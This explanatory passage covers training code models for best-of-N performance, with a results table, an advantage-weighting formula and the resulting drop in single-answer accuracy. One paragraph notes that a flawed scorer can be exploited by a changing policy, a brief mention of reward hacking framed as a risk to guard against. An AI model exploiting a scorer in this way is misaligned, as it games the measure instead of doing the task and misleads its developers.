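Bagirov and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct on programming problems, using the share of tests passed as the score. Their method also adjusts for updating the model several times on the same outputs. The table shows the average score of a single output and the average highest score among 128 outputs.

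| Training | CodeContests, 1 output | CodeContests, best of 128 | LiveCodeBench, 1 output | LiveCodeBench, best of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.317 | 0.710 | 0.266 | 0.598 |
| Ordinary, one epoch | 0.401 | 0.701 | 0.343 | 0.608 |
| Ordinary, four epochs | 0.404 | 0.703 | 0.347 | 0.627 |
| For max@k, one epoch | 0.370 | 0.718 | 0.338 | 0.616 |

On CodeContests, training for max@k improved the best-of-128 score but worsened the score for a single output. On LiveCodeBench, four epochs of ordinary training scored better on both measures, so the benefit of training for max@k isn't certain.

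*Compute Aligned Training* (Ousherovitch and Tewari, 2026) adapts training to several ways of using extra outputs. For best-of-N, the method multiplies each output's advantage by N × P^(N−1), where P is the share of outputs that score lower. At N = 16, this factor is 13.8 for an output at the 99th percentile, 3.3 at the 90th and 0.0005 at the median, so the policy learns almost entirely from the highest-scoring outputs. In a related experiment with supervised fine-tuning, training to increase the chance that at least one of 64 answers is correct raised it from 59.8% to 67.6%, but lowered the accuracy of single answers from 15.8% to 13.5%.

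With these objectives, precision among the highest scores matters as much in training as in selection. Suppose the scorer wrongly gives the worst of the four outputs in the example a score of 1.1. That output would receive 58% of the total positive advantage in ordinary training, 70% with max@2 and all of it with max@3. The scorer must still resist exploitation, because the policy keeps changing.

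The system also needs a good selector after training. Bagirov and colleagues used test results both for training and for choosing the best of 128 programs. If a less reliable scorer chooses the answer, users may see the lower accuracy of single outputs without gaining much from the better ones.
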